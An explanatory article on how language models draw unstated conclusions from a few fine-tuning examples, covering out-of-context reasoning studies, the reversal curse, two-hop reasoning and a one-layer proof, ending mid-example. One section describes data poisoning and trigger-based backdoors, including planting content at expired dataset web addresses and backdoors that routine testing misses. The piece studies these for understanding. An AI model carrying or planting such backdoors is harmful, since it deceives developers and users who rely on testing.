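# How a few training examples can make a language model draw unstated conclusions, and what this means for knowledge editing and data poisoning

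## Out-of-context reasoning and four ways to count training data

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of text, and developers often train it further on a small set of their own documents. After this further training, the model can assert things that none of the new documents state. Some of these assertions follow from the documents, and some are nonsense. The effect matters most when there are only a few new documents. A developer who corrects one fact may then change the model's answers to many other questions, and an outsider who slips a little text into the training data may change how the model behaves.

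### Next-token training, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how it computes these probabilities. Training compares the probabilities with the token that actually follows in a passage of real text, then adjusts each weight slightly to make that token more probable. The error is usually measured by a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token: about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1, about 0.7 for 0.5, and zero for 1. This penalty does not depend on whether the sentence is true. In practice, each adjustment uses a small group of passages, called a batch.

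The long initial phase, pretraining, gives the model its general command of language and facts. *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that today's leading models have more than a trillion weights and are trained on tens of trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. The procedure can be exactly the same, with the same penalty and the same kind of adjustment, but the data are different and the weights already encode a great deal when fine-tuning begins.

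Full fine-tuning changes every weight. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) is a small set of added weights that a developer trains while the original weights stay fixed. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method. A layer normally multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W. The added weights form two thin matrices, B and A, and the layer computes Wx + BAx instead. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is at first identical to the original. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, a size used in GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, while B and A at rank two have about 49,000 in total.

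Thinking Machines found that adapters, despite their small size, can match full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets if the developer gets a few details right. Adapters fell behind when the data exceeded their capacity, when the batches were large (in some settings), and when the developer attached them only to the model's attention layers, which carry information from one token to another. A handful of examples is unlikely to exceed an adapter's capacity, but batch size and placement can matter even with little data. Thinking Machines also compared only prediction error, and two models with the same error on their training text could still draw different conclusions about other matters.

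### Conclusions that no training sentence states

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on three sentences: "Alice lives in Paris", "Alice speaks French" and "Raul lives in Paris". The developer then asks which language Raul speaks, and the model answers "French". No training sentence connects Raul with French, and the question does not mention Paris. The example follows *Generalization or Hallucination?*, in which Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on lists of such invented people. Living in Paris is the fact, and speaking French is the implication. Alice is a training subject because she appears in training with both, while Raul is a test subject because he appears with only the fact.

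This is called out-of-context reasoning, where "context" means the prompt and whatever the model has written so far. When a model reasons in context, the steps appear in that text. A user might type that Raul lives in Paris and that Parisians speak French, or the model might write out both steps before answering, so a reader can check the argument. When the reasoning is out of context, the reader sees only a question and an answer, with no steps to check.

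Researchers disagree about what the term covers. In the short primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans (2026) applies it whenever a model reaches a conclusion that needs non-trivial reasoning and that reasoning is absent from the context. This can happen without fine-tuning. In one of his examples, a model is asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. If it immediately answers "Camilo José Cela" without writing out any steps, it has presumably combined two facts from pretraining (her birth year, 1989, and that year's laureate) in a single forward pass.

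Huang and colleagues define out-of-context reasoning more narrowly, as deducing implications by associating pieces of trained knowledge, but also more broadly, because the association need not make sense. If the training subjects who live in Paris all happen to program in Java, a model may conclude that Raul programs in Java too. The model learns this spurious association because the two things occurred together in its data, though neither explains the other. Huang and colleagues count the Java answer as out-of-context reasoning just as much as the French one. Evans's definition includes probabilistic and inductive reasoning as well as logical deduction, so the Java answer might qualify as a poor induction, depending on how broadly one reads "reasoning".

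Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) gave an older account in *Taken out of context*, which stresses the use of remembered facts that the prompt does not directly mention. They fine-tuned models on statements about invented products, such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin", then asked the models how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather. The right response was in German, although the prompt mentioned neither German nor Pangolin. In all three accounts, the model reaches a conclusion whose reasoning steps, and often whose premises, come from training and not from the prompt.

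The differences still affect what an experiment can establish. The Nobel question tests whether a model can combine facts it already holds. The Java case tests whether a model can learn a new link from examples about a few people and apply it to someone else. The French case lies in between, because the connection between Paris and French appeared many times in the pretraining data, and fine-tuning only had to link Raul to Paris.

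Evans concedes that researchers often cannot be sure whether a model reasoned or simply remembered the answer. Testing with invented people removes much of that doubt, since no earlier document can have recorded which languages they speak. But pretraining still helps the model with invented people, so the false conclusion about Java is clearer evidence of how much a few examples can do by themselves.

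### Editing, poisoning and backdoors

Knowledge editing means changing a trained model's answers about a chosen fact, either by altering its weights directly or by training it further. For example, in *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) edited a model to give 450°F instead of 350°F as the usual temperature for baking cakes. A ripple effect is a resulting change in related answers, such as new advice on safety in commercial bakeries.

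Editors want some ripples and not others. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, set out four standard measures of an edit:

- Reliability: the model gives the new answer to the prompts used in the edit.
- Generalisation: it also gives the new answer when the question is paraphrased.
- Locality: its answers to unrelated questions stay as they were.
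- Portability: it carries the new fact into further reasoning.

Locality and portability conflict when it is unclear which questions count as related. A higher oven temperature plausibly affects a bakery's maintenance budget, but the person writing the test has to judge whether it should also change advice about roasting vegetables.

Data poisoning means placing material in training data to change how the resulting model behaves. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, describes it as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. This control can be cheap. Developers collect pretraining text from all over the web, and some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy an expired address on the list and put new content there.

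A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is in the prompt. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built models that wrote ordinary text until a trigger phrase appeared, then gibberish. Routine testing can miss a backdoor because testers who do not know the trigger have no reason to type it.

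### Four meanings of "few"

Studies in this area tend to report that surprisingly little data was enough, but they measure it in different units. Huang and colleagues count training subjects, which are those shown with both a fact and its implication. They found that models could learn an association from as few as four training subjects for each pairing of a fact with an implication. The full training set is much larger. Their datasets had five pairings, and one subject in five was a training subject, so four per pairing comes to 20 training subjects and 80 test subjects. The training set then holds a fact for each of the 100 subjects and an implication for each of the 20 training subjects, or 120 statements in all.

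Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, count presentations, the number of times that training uses the same text. They studied priming, a rise in the probability of a newly learned word in contexts where it does not belong. In their standard runs, a single odd text made up an eighth of the training data for 20 to 40 consecutive batches, taking one of the eight places in each batch. When they also tried spacing the text out to one batch in every 20, three presentations were enough to reveal their main pattern, in which words to which the model had assigned low probability beforehand caused more priming.

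Other researchers count documents, and one fact can appear in tens of thousands of them. Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims through synthetic document fine-tuning, which is fine-tuning on many generated texts that treat a chosen claim as true. For each claim, they used 40,000 such texts mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Berglund and colleagues described only seven chatbots, but wrote each description in 300 different ways, for a total of 2,100 versions. Documents also vary in length: some are one short sentence, while the poisoned documents in the experiments of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens.

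The last measure is the share of the corpus, which is the whole body of training text. For poisoning, the number of poisoned documents is called the poison count, and their share of the training data is called the poisoning rate. The same count can give very different rates. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor, and these made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for their smallest model and 0.00016% for their largest.

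The four measures can differ widely. In an invented example, a developer tries four training runs to teach a model that residents of a made-up town speak a made-up language.

| Run | Subjects with both fact and implication | Presentations of each text | Relevant documents | Documents in the corpus | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| B | 1,000 | 3 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
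| C | 4 | 3 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
| D | 4 | 750 | 4 | 1,000,000 | 0.0004% |

In every run, the model trains on relevant texts 3,000 times in total. Yet the developer could truthfully describe run A as learning from four people, from three presentations of each document, from a thousand documents or from 0.1% of the data. Run B has 250 times as many people as run A but otherwise matches it. Run D has by far the smallest share of relevant documents, but its four texts are repeated so often that they make up about 0.1% of what the model processes, the same as in run A. This assumes that the rest of the corpus goes through training three times.

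There is no reason to expect the four runs to produce the same model. Berglund and colleagues compared something close to runs A and D by keeping the size of the fine-tuning set fixed and varying the share of paraphrases. Models trained on pure repetition acted on the chatbot descriptions about 0% of the time, while those trained with 10% paraphrases clearly beat an untrained baseline of 2%. These were GPT-3-generation models, and later ones may need less variety, but the result is a reason not to treat a count of presentations as a count of documents.

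### Taught and inferred behaviour

It also matters whether the training data contained the behaviour being tested. Training taught the gibberish backdoor directly. Each poisoned document consisted of normal text, then the trigger, then random tokens, and the test consisted of normal text followed by the trigger. The model had to generalise a little because the surrounding text was new, but the data already paired the trigger with the response. With Raul, the tested sentence was nowhere in the data, and the model had to infer it. The same is true of the German-speaking chatbot if the fine-tuning set describes the chatbot without showing any of its replies. Narrow-to-broad generalisation, a change in behaviour across many subjects after fine-tuning on one narrow subject, is also inferred. One example is emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of bad answer makes a model behave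 badly in general.

Many results fall between these poles. An edited model that repeats its new fact in the words of the edit is reproducing what it was trained on. If it answers a paraphrased question, it has generalized slightly, and if it works out a consequence that the edit never mentioned, it has inferred something. The distinction is harder to draw with synthetic documents. Slocum and colleagues generated theirs from a long description of a world in which the false claim holds, and the description included some of the claim's implications. When the fine-tuned model later gets an implication right, it may have inferred it, or the answer may have been in a training document. To find out, a researcher has to search the training data for the tested conclusion, which is easy with 120 short statements but laborious with 40,000 documents.

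A model can learn a backdoor or infer an unstated conclusion from little data, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Souly and colleagues found that the success of a backdoor depends mainly on the poison count and hardly at all on the poisoning rate. Their experiments used triggers that appear in the training data next to the response, and did not test whether the same holds for conclusions that a model must infer. We also cannot work out from four training subjects how many web pages an attacker would have to plant.

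## Fine-tuning tests with invented facts

The figure of four training subjects comes from a small experiment in which Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five open-weight models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on one-line statements about 100 invented people. Each run took less than an hour. Earlier attempts to make models combine newly learned facts had mostly failed, or had used thousands of examples. Much of the difference is due to Huang and colleagues including other people in the training data for whom both the fact and its implication were true.

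### A hundred invented people

In each dataset, every one of the five pairs of a fact and an implication has four training subjects, and the model has to supply the implication for 16 test subjects. The design comes from work by Feng and colleagues on "extractive structures", the parts inside a model that carry out such inferences. Huang and colleagues built five datasets this way:

- City and language, with real pairings such as Paris and French.
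- City and language with the languages shuffled, so that people in Paris speak Mandarin and people in Berlin speak French. This is the counterfactual version.
- Country of birth and programming language, as in "Daniel Gray was born in Brazil" and "Daniel Gray codes in Assembly".
- Profession and a colour the person dislikes.
- The sport a person plays and the music they listen to.

Only the first dataset uses links that the models could be expected to know from pretraining.

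Every batch held the whole training set, so 100 passes through it changed the weights only 100 times. About 17% of the statements gave an implication. The results were sensitive to the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the weights. Huang and colleagues tried six learning rates for every model and dataset, and reported results from the one that did best on the test subjects. This makes the scores look somewhat better than they should, since a developer without the test answers could not choose the rate that way.

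To score a model, the researchers ranked ten candidate answers, the five facts and the five implications, by the probability the model gave each one. The top candidate has rank 0 and the bottom one rank 9, so a lower rank for the correct implication is better. The table shows that implication's average rank, with the standard error over three runs in brackets.

| Association | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | OLMo-7B | Qwen-2-7B |
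|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City–language (real) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.07 (0.03) | 0.13 (0.01) |
| City–language (counterfactual) | 0.19 (0.20) | 1.18 (0.61) | 2.10 (0.01) | 1.33 (0.49) | 4.55 (2.33) |
| Country–code | 0.19 (0.07) | 0.77 (0.10) | 1.48 (0.52) | 0.15 (0.13) | 3.63 (1.10) |
| Profession–colour | 1.64 (0.01) | 0.93 (0.21) | 1.15 (0.56) | 1.84 (0.23) | 0.82 (0.34) |
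| Sport–music | 0.56 (0.01) | 0.63 (0.22) | 1.28 (0.13) | 0.17 (0.01) | 0.40 (0.08) |

### What guessing would score

These averages mean little without a score for guessing. Putting the ten candidates in random order would give the correct one an average rank of 4.5, but 2.0 is a stricter baseline for the country–code dataset. Every implication there follows the words "codes in", so a model can quickly learn that a programming language comes next without learning who uses which. It would then rank the five languages 0 to 4, and the correct one would average 2.0. This is true even if the model gives everyone the same ordering, because each language is correct for the same number of people.

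The real city–language scores, from 0.00 to 0.13, are far better than 2.0, but pretraining helped there. The 20 scores for the four invented associations are mixed. Twelve are more than two standard errors below 2.0, and another five are below it by less than that, such as OLMo's 1.84 on professions and colours. The other three are above 2.0: Mistral's 2.10 and Qwen-2's 4.55 on counterfactual languages, and Qwen-2's 3.63 on countries and programming languages. Each score comes from only three runs, so the standard errors and this grouping are rough.

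When the correct language is counterfactual, pretraining favors the real language instead. A model that still put the real language first and ordered the other four at random would give the correct language an average rank of 2.5. Mistral's 2.10 is hard to distinguish from a mix of that pattern and random guessing. Qwen-2's 4.55 is more unusual, because an average above 4 is possible only if the model sometimes ranked a city above the correct language. In those cases, it had not learned what kind of word should come next.

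An average rank also doesn't show how often the model's first choice was right. Gemma-2's average of 0.19 on counterfactual languages means the correct answer came first at least 81% of the time, since every miss adds at least 1 to the sum of the ranks. That is a strong result after four examples per city. Llama-3's 1.18 on the same dataset is better than guessing, but a model could get that average without ever ranking the correct answer first.

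Four training subjects per pair were enough for some models and some associations. Sport and music worked for all five models, but counterfactual languages worked clearly only for Gemma-2. Huang and colleagues' table has no runs with two or three subjects, so four may not be the minimum. In their theorem for a one-layer model, the effect depends on the proportion of training subjects rather than their number.

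Huang and colleagues repeated the test with 500 real names from PopQA, a public collection of questions and answers. They paired ten birthplaces with ten sports at random and gave the sport for half of the people, or about 25 training subjects per pair. The training examples were now questions with answers, such as "Q: In what city was Antoine Richard born? A: Vinga". With 20 candidates ranked from 0, the correct sport would have an average rank of 9.5 in random order, or 4.5 if the ten sports came first in random order. Its mean rank was 0.68 for Gemma-2, 1.36 for Mistral, 1.41 for OLMo and 3.30 for Qwen-2. Llama-3 averaged 2.29, but its standard error of 4.26 is too large to support any conclusion. Huang and colleagues describe this as real-world data, but only the names, places and sports are real. The links between them are still invented, and each pair had six times as many training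 subjects as before. The result still shows that the effect can occur with a different format and with names that may have been in the models' original training data.

### Acting on a description

Two years earlier, Berglund and colleagues had much less success with their invented chatbots. They first trained the largest GPT-3 model on 300 copies of each chatbot's description, for up to five passes. They then tested whether the model could behave as the named chatbot would, for example, by replying in German, giving the opposite of an adjective, or answering a country's name with its international calling code. The model scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and they attributed the difference to noise in the automatic scoring of one task.

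When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases of each description, accuracy rose to 17%. The paraphrases varied a good deal in style ("Want German? Talk to Pangolin"), but the researchers checked by hand that none showed the task being done. Adding examples of three other chatbots doing their tasks raised accuracy further, but only when the training data also had paraphrases. Even the smallest models could learn to repeat a description in answer to a new question. Acting on the description was harder, and larger models were clearly better at it.

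Huang and colleagues used a single wording for each relation and repeated it 100 times. They likely managed without paraphrases partly because their test was easier. A prompt such as "Raul codes in" is the start of a training sentence with a different name, and the model only has to finish it, whereas a chatbot model has to turn an English sentence about German into a reply in German. Huang and colleagues also used newer models, although much smaller ones than the largest GPT-3. The need for paraphrases may depend on how far the test departs from the form of the training text, but neither study tested this directly.

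Accuracy fell again when the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, which required the model to combine two documents. The best average score was 9%, from a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters. But with a certain prompt, GPT-3 models replied in German to most of the test questions, which would be very hard to explain if they had not combined the two documents.

### The reversal curse

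Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported a simpler failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and then asked it who directed the film. The training sentences always put the name first for some celebrities and the description first for others.

| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
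|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% score is low partly because answers were marked on exact wording, and a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. Marking does not explain the zeros, because when the model saw a description that had followed its name in training, it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the same data. The researchers called this failure to learn "B is A" from "A is B" the reversal curse.

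Paraphrases did not help this time, even with 30 wordings of each fact. The training data also described another group of celebrities in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that names and descriptions can be swapped. That did not help either, nor did increasing the dataset from 3,000 examples to 40,000. GPT-4 showed a milder form of the problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. The model had no difficulty reversing a statement that was in the prompt.

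The reversal curse also appeared in a newer model than GPT-3. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the same kind of celebrity data and had it choose between four names, so guessing would be right a quarter of the time. The fine-tuned model scored close to zero because it always chose a name it had learned to produce during training, whatever the description in the prompt. When the researchers instead put the whole training set into the prompt, with no fine-tuning, the model scored close to the maximum.

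Lampinen and colleagues found a partial exception in a richer dataset, which described 110 categories of animals and objects in about 2,200 short articles, with nonsense words replacing the real ones. Fine-tuning on these articles produced reversals somewhat more often than chance. They suspect that the other facts in the articles helped. If a model has learned that birds include eagles and also that eagles have wings, it has a second way to conclude that an eagle is a bird, even if only by association rather than deduction. Models may therefore draw more unstated conclusions from facts that belong to a larger body of knowledge than from isolated facts about invented celebrities. But when the training data gave only the parent category of a new category, models were still poor at working out the rest, and even having the documents in the prompt helped very little.

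Lampinen and colleagues also found a practical remedy. They gave a model the training documents in its prompt, had it write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, and added this text to the fine-tuning data. On the celebrity test, fine-tuning then did about as well as putting all the documents in the prompt, and on parts of the richer dataset it did better. The method is useful to developers who need a model to answer correctly about the consequences of a new fact, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning on the fact alone leads a model to infer them, because many of the tested conclusions are now in the training data.

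Other remedies change the training task, for example by hiding words anywhere in a sentence and having the model restore them. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared two such methods on four sets of reversal tests. The models answered reversed questions correctly only if training had explicitly made them predict the entity that answers the question. Even then, they seemed to store the two directions separately, with little sign of a single fact usable in both.

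### Two facts learned apart

Two-hop questions, which need two facts in sequence, are another hard case. The Nobel question about Taylor Swift's birth year is an example. The item that connects the two facts, here the year 1989, is called the bridge. For *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 trios, each made up of two spouses and the second spouse's birthplace. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in the town of Showing. For 450 trios, the training data included both the separate facts and the answer to the combined question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"). For the other 243, it included only the separate facts. With each question worded 30 ways, there were 68,580 training examples.

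All four models in the test, including GPT-4o, learned the separate facts. They could usually answer the new combined questions if they first wrote out that Russ's spouse is Hay, but they scored at chance without writing this step. Balesni and colleagues tried training the first facts into earlier layers of the model and the second facts into later ones, since a model has to look them up in that order. They also tried an extra training signal that rewarded an internal representation of the spouse, but neither method worked.

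Two changes to the data did work. One was to always put both facts about a trio in the same training document, after which the models answered some combined questions correctly. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model can then link Russ to Showing directly, because the town follows his name in the same text. Counting training documents can therefore be misleading, since two facts may have an effect in one document that they don't have in separate documents.

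The other change was to use one fact that the model had already learned in pretraining. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B about 20 invented facts at a time, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". They then asked who created her favourite language, or in what year it first appeared. The model answered about 20% of these questions correctly without writing out any steps. It got the pretraining fact right only about 65% of the time, so it combined the two facts in perhaps a third of the cases where it could have. The example of Raul and his French also involves one new fact and one old one.

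Models have since become much better at combining facts from pretraining. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested models on questions that combine well-known facts, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year you get by adding the atomic number of technetium to 1900. Models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

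| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro are higher because the numbers from 1 to 300 followed each question as filler. The filler carries no information about the answer, but it gives the model more tokens over which to compute. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-hop questions and Opus 4 scored 17%. Google offers no way to switch off Gemini's written reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround and rejected any reply that included reasoning. There is still a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without showing it, which would make its score too high.

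Much smaller models still struggle with two-hop questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models with up to 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training. Every model was right at least 99.1% of the time when asked directly for a person's birth year, but most scored close to random guessing on what is arguably the simplest two-hop version of that question. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers, which have the standard design for language models, reached about 50%.

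Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, compared how well the same models use facts learned in pretraining and facts learned in fine-tuning. Shi fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on changed facts, such as a person being a citizen of Japan, using one sentence and six paraphrases for each change. The models repeated the new facts 97% to 100% of the time, and they could already recall 86% to 91% of the other facts needed for the test questions. But they correctly answered only about 30% of questions that combined the two, such as who is the head of state of that person's country, compared with 51% to 54% of the equivalent questions about the original facts. In a quarter to a half of the errors, the models gave the bridge between the two facts, such as "Japan", as the answer.

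Accuracy depends heavily on where the new fact falls in the chain. When it comes last, the correct answer is the word the model learned to say, and plain fine-tuning was right 81% to 89% of the time. Shi traced the lower accuracy when the new fact comes first to how fine-tuning stores it. The model learns to say "Japan", but its internal representation of "that person's country" is still closer to the old country. Adding a term to the training penalty that corrected this raised accuracy to between 62% and 71%, with no two-hop questions in the training data. That is higher than the models' accuracy on facts they already knew. So a model can combine a new fact with old ones after seeing only a few sentences about it, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reliably teach it to do so.

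### Thousands of distances to one city

Models can also infer facts that no single training example comes close to stating, though the published demonstrations used far more data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) replaced the names of five large cities with labels such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance or direction from a hidden city to a known one, such as 16,900 km to Sydney. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them with figures from pretraining. When asked which city City 50337 was, the model correctly named Paris 56% of the time, averaged over ten fine-tuned models. It also gave an average probability of 57% to the correct local food in a multiple-choice question, which required it to work out the location first.

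Each model made one pass through 25,225 training examples, 5,045 for each hidden city. In another task, the model had to work out a mathematical function from pairs of inputs and outputs, with about 5,000 relevant examples for each function. A logic task used up to 32,000 examples. Treutlein and colleagues did not test how few examples would work, so fewer might be enough. The models never learned some of the functions, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them.

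Here, fine-tuning beat putting the examples in the prompt, the opposite of what Lampinen and colleagues found. Differences between the tasks explain at least part of this. In the celebrity test, one sentence in the prompt contains everything the model needs, and the model only has to reverse it. In the city test, no single distance identifies Paris, so the model has to combine many noisy measurements. Treutlein and colleagues also put at most 200 examples in the prompt and did not let the model reason in writing. They chose their tasks to show off fine-tuning and made no special effort to improve the prompting results. Neither study shows that one way of supplying information generally leads to better inferences than the other.

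### Showing the link on other people

In the counterfactual version of Huang and colleagues' experiment, Raul lives in Paris, and the training data include four other people who live in Paris and speak Mandarin. The data therefore already contain the link that the model needs for Raul. The reversal experiment had no equivalent, because each description fits only one person. If Daphne Barrington is the only director of her film, the model can't learn from examples about other celebrities how to get from the film to her name.

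Two-hop questions about invented couples have the same gap. No one else in the data is married to Hay, so no training answer about another person uses Hay's birthplace. The 450 worked cases showed a general procedure for combining a marriage with a birthplace, and the celebrities described in both orders showed a general rule about word order. Models failed to apply either one to new cases, but some learned a particular link, such as the one between Paris and Mandarin, from data about four people.

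Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a similar pattern in a more controlled experiment. They trained small transformers from scratch on made-up symbols, so pretraining could not have supplied any answers. The models learned every individual fact, along with the answers to some two-hop questions. They could then answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had already served as the second step of another training question, but accuracy stayed near chance, however long training went on, if that fact had appeared only on its own. The models made some progress late in training even when the first fact had never been part of a two-hop question. This matches Raul's case, where his address is new but the training data already uses the step from Paris to a language for other people.

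It may also help explain why facts from pretraining are easier to combine. A well-known fact about Scala or Japan appears in many documents, and some of them probably use it as a step towards something else. Training includes no such uses of an invented fact that appears only as a bare statement. Shi's results show that this cannot be the full explanation, since changing how the model stored the new fact made it usable without any examples of its use.

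The reversal curse offers another test of the explanation, because it should weaken if the training data shows the missing link. To supply this link, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added seemingly uninformative sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to training data containing facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob". Fine-tuning on both raised the share of reversals that a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters got right from almost zero to as much as 50%.

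Their explanation recasts the problem in terms of facts and implications by treating "Alice's husband" as if he were a separate person from Bob. In the training data, this person has a name, Bob, which is the fact, and a wife, Alice, which is the implication. He has a wife in the data because "the wife of Alice's husband is Alice" only means that Alice is Alice. Bob himself appears with only the fact, that his name is Bob. "Alice's husband" is therefore a training subject and Bob is a test subject, so asking for Bob's wife is the same kind of question as asking which language Raul speaks.

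Ma and colleagues prove that the two tasks are equivalent in a one-layer model. In the simplest case, the model represents "husband" and "wife" by exactly opposite vectors, which cancel when added, so "the wife of Alice's husband" and "Alice" become the same input. A real language model will meet this condition only approximately. If the equivalence still holds there, one training subject per pair can sometimes be enough.

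The findings of Coda-Forno and colleagues allow a simpler explanation of the same result. Training on "The name of Alice is Alice" also gives the model practice in predicting "Alice" after a prompt, which training on "Alice's husband is Bob" does not. The extra sentences might help partly for that reason, whether or not the model treats "Alice's husband" as a person. The same doubt applies to Huang and colleagues' training subjects, who show the link between Paris and Mandarin but also give the model practice in producing "Mandarin" after "speaks". Practice alone may well explain how a model reaches a score of 2.0, but it cannot explain scores well below that, because the model still has to choose the right language for each person.

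These experiments are also hard to compare directly because they differ in models, wording and scoring. A more direct test would start from Huang and colleagues' datasets and remove training subjects one at a time, while using people whose city is never mentioned to keep each language in the training data. The model would then get the same practice with the answers but less and less evidence of the link between city and language.

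## A mathematical proof in a one-layer model

The fine-tuning tests do not explain why an association shown for four people carries over to others, so Huang and colleagues studied a model simple enough that they could prove what it learns in training. Under certain assumptions, this model extends an association to new people even if the training data include it for only one person per pair. Whether it does so depends on a design detail that does not affect what the model can compute.

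### The task in symbols

The symbolic task is the Raul example without the English. Each person, city and language is a single arbitrary token. The task has two relations, "lives in" and "speaks", with n cities as the facts and n languages as the implications. Each city is paired with a language, and everyone who lives in the city speaks that language. Given a person, a relation and an end marker, the model has to pick the right answer from the 2n cities and languages.

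The subjects are split into training and test subjects as in the fine-tuning tests, with m_train training subjects and m_test test subjects per pair. The main experiment had 20 pairs, each with one training subject and three test subjects, for a total of 80 subjects. The model was trained on 100 statements (80 facts and 20 implications) and tested on the 60 implications left out of training.

### One table of scores, stored in two ways

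The model is a single attention layer. Attention gives a weight to each token in the input, and the layer then converts the weighted tokens into a score for each possible answer. Huang and colleagues used linear attention, which omits the standard step that makes the weights positive and has them add up to one. If the subject and the relation always get the same weight, the model amounts to a table W, with a row for each answer and a column for each subject and relation. The score of an answer is the sum of two entries:

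score(answer) = W(answer, subject) + W(answer, relation)

The higher an answer's score, the more probable the model makes it.

The "speaks" column can raise all the languages above all the cities, but it is the same for everyone, so only Raul's own column can raise French above the other languages for him. That column needs a high entry for Paris, so that the model can answer where he lives, and a high entry for French. The statement "Raul lives in Paris" trains the Paris entry directly, but no statement directly trains the French entry.

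If the model answers "French" when asked about Raul's language, the inference therefore took place during training, which put French in Raul's column. The model does not look up Raul's city when asked, because a transformer generally needs at least two attention layers for a two-step lookup, and this model has one.

A model can store the table in two ways. In the merged form, W is one matrix and training adjusts its entries directly. In the separate form, W is the product of two matrices. The value matrix holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each subject and relation, and the output matrix holds a vector for each answer. The entry for Raul and French is the dot product of their two vectors, found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results.

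Real transformers keep the two matrices separate, but theorists often merge them into one table to simplify the mathematics. Huang and colleagues prove that both forms can express the same functions if the vectors are long enough, because any merged table can then be written as the product of two separate matrices.

In the experiment, both forms learned all 100 statements, reaching zero training loss. Only the separate form reached zero loss on the 60 missing implications. The merged form learned nothing about which language each test subject speaks.

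In the merged form, training changes an entry in Raul's column only when Raul is in the input, and the only training statement about him is that he lives in Paris. Every language is an equally wrong answer to where he lives, so training lowers all the language entries in his column by the same amount, and the entry for French never becomes larger than the entry for German.

In the separate form, training on statements about other people can change the entry for Raul and French. Training on the two statements about Alice moves the vectors for Paris and French towards Alice's vector, so they point partly in the same direction. Moving Raul's vector towards Paris therefore also moves it towards French.

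Huang and colleagues solved a smaller case, with three cities and four people in each, in which the vectors fit into three dimensions. All the people's vectors lie in one plane. The vectors for "lives in" and "speaks" are perpendicular to that plane and point in opposite directions. The sum of a person's vector and the "speaks" vector points almost exactly along the vector for that person's language. This also holds for people whose language was never in the data.

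### Two ways to measure the size of a matrix

The proof determines which table the adjustments eventually lead to, without following them one by one. That table depends on how one measures the size of a matrix.

The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the matrix stretches things in different directions. A 2×2 matrix turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse, and its singular values are half the length and half the width of that ellipse. If one row is a multiple of the other, the ellipse collapses into a line and one singular value is zero. The nuclear norm therefore tends to be small when the rows repeat a few patterns.

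A small example, which is not from Huang and colleagues' paper, shows the difference. Suppose training has settled three entries of this table at 1 and left x open:

| | Lives in Paris | Speaks French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

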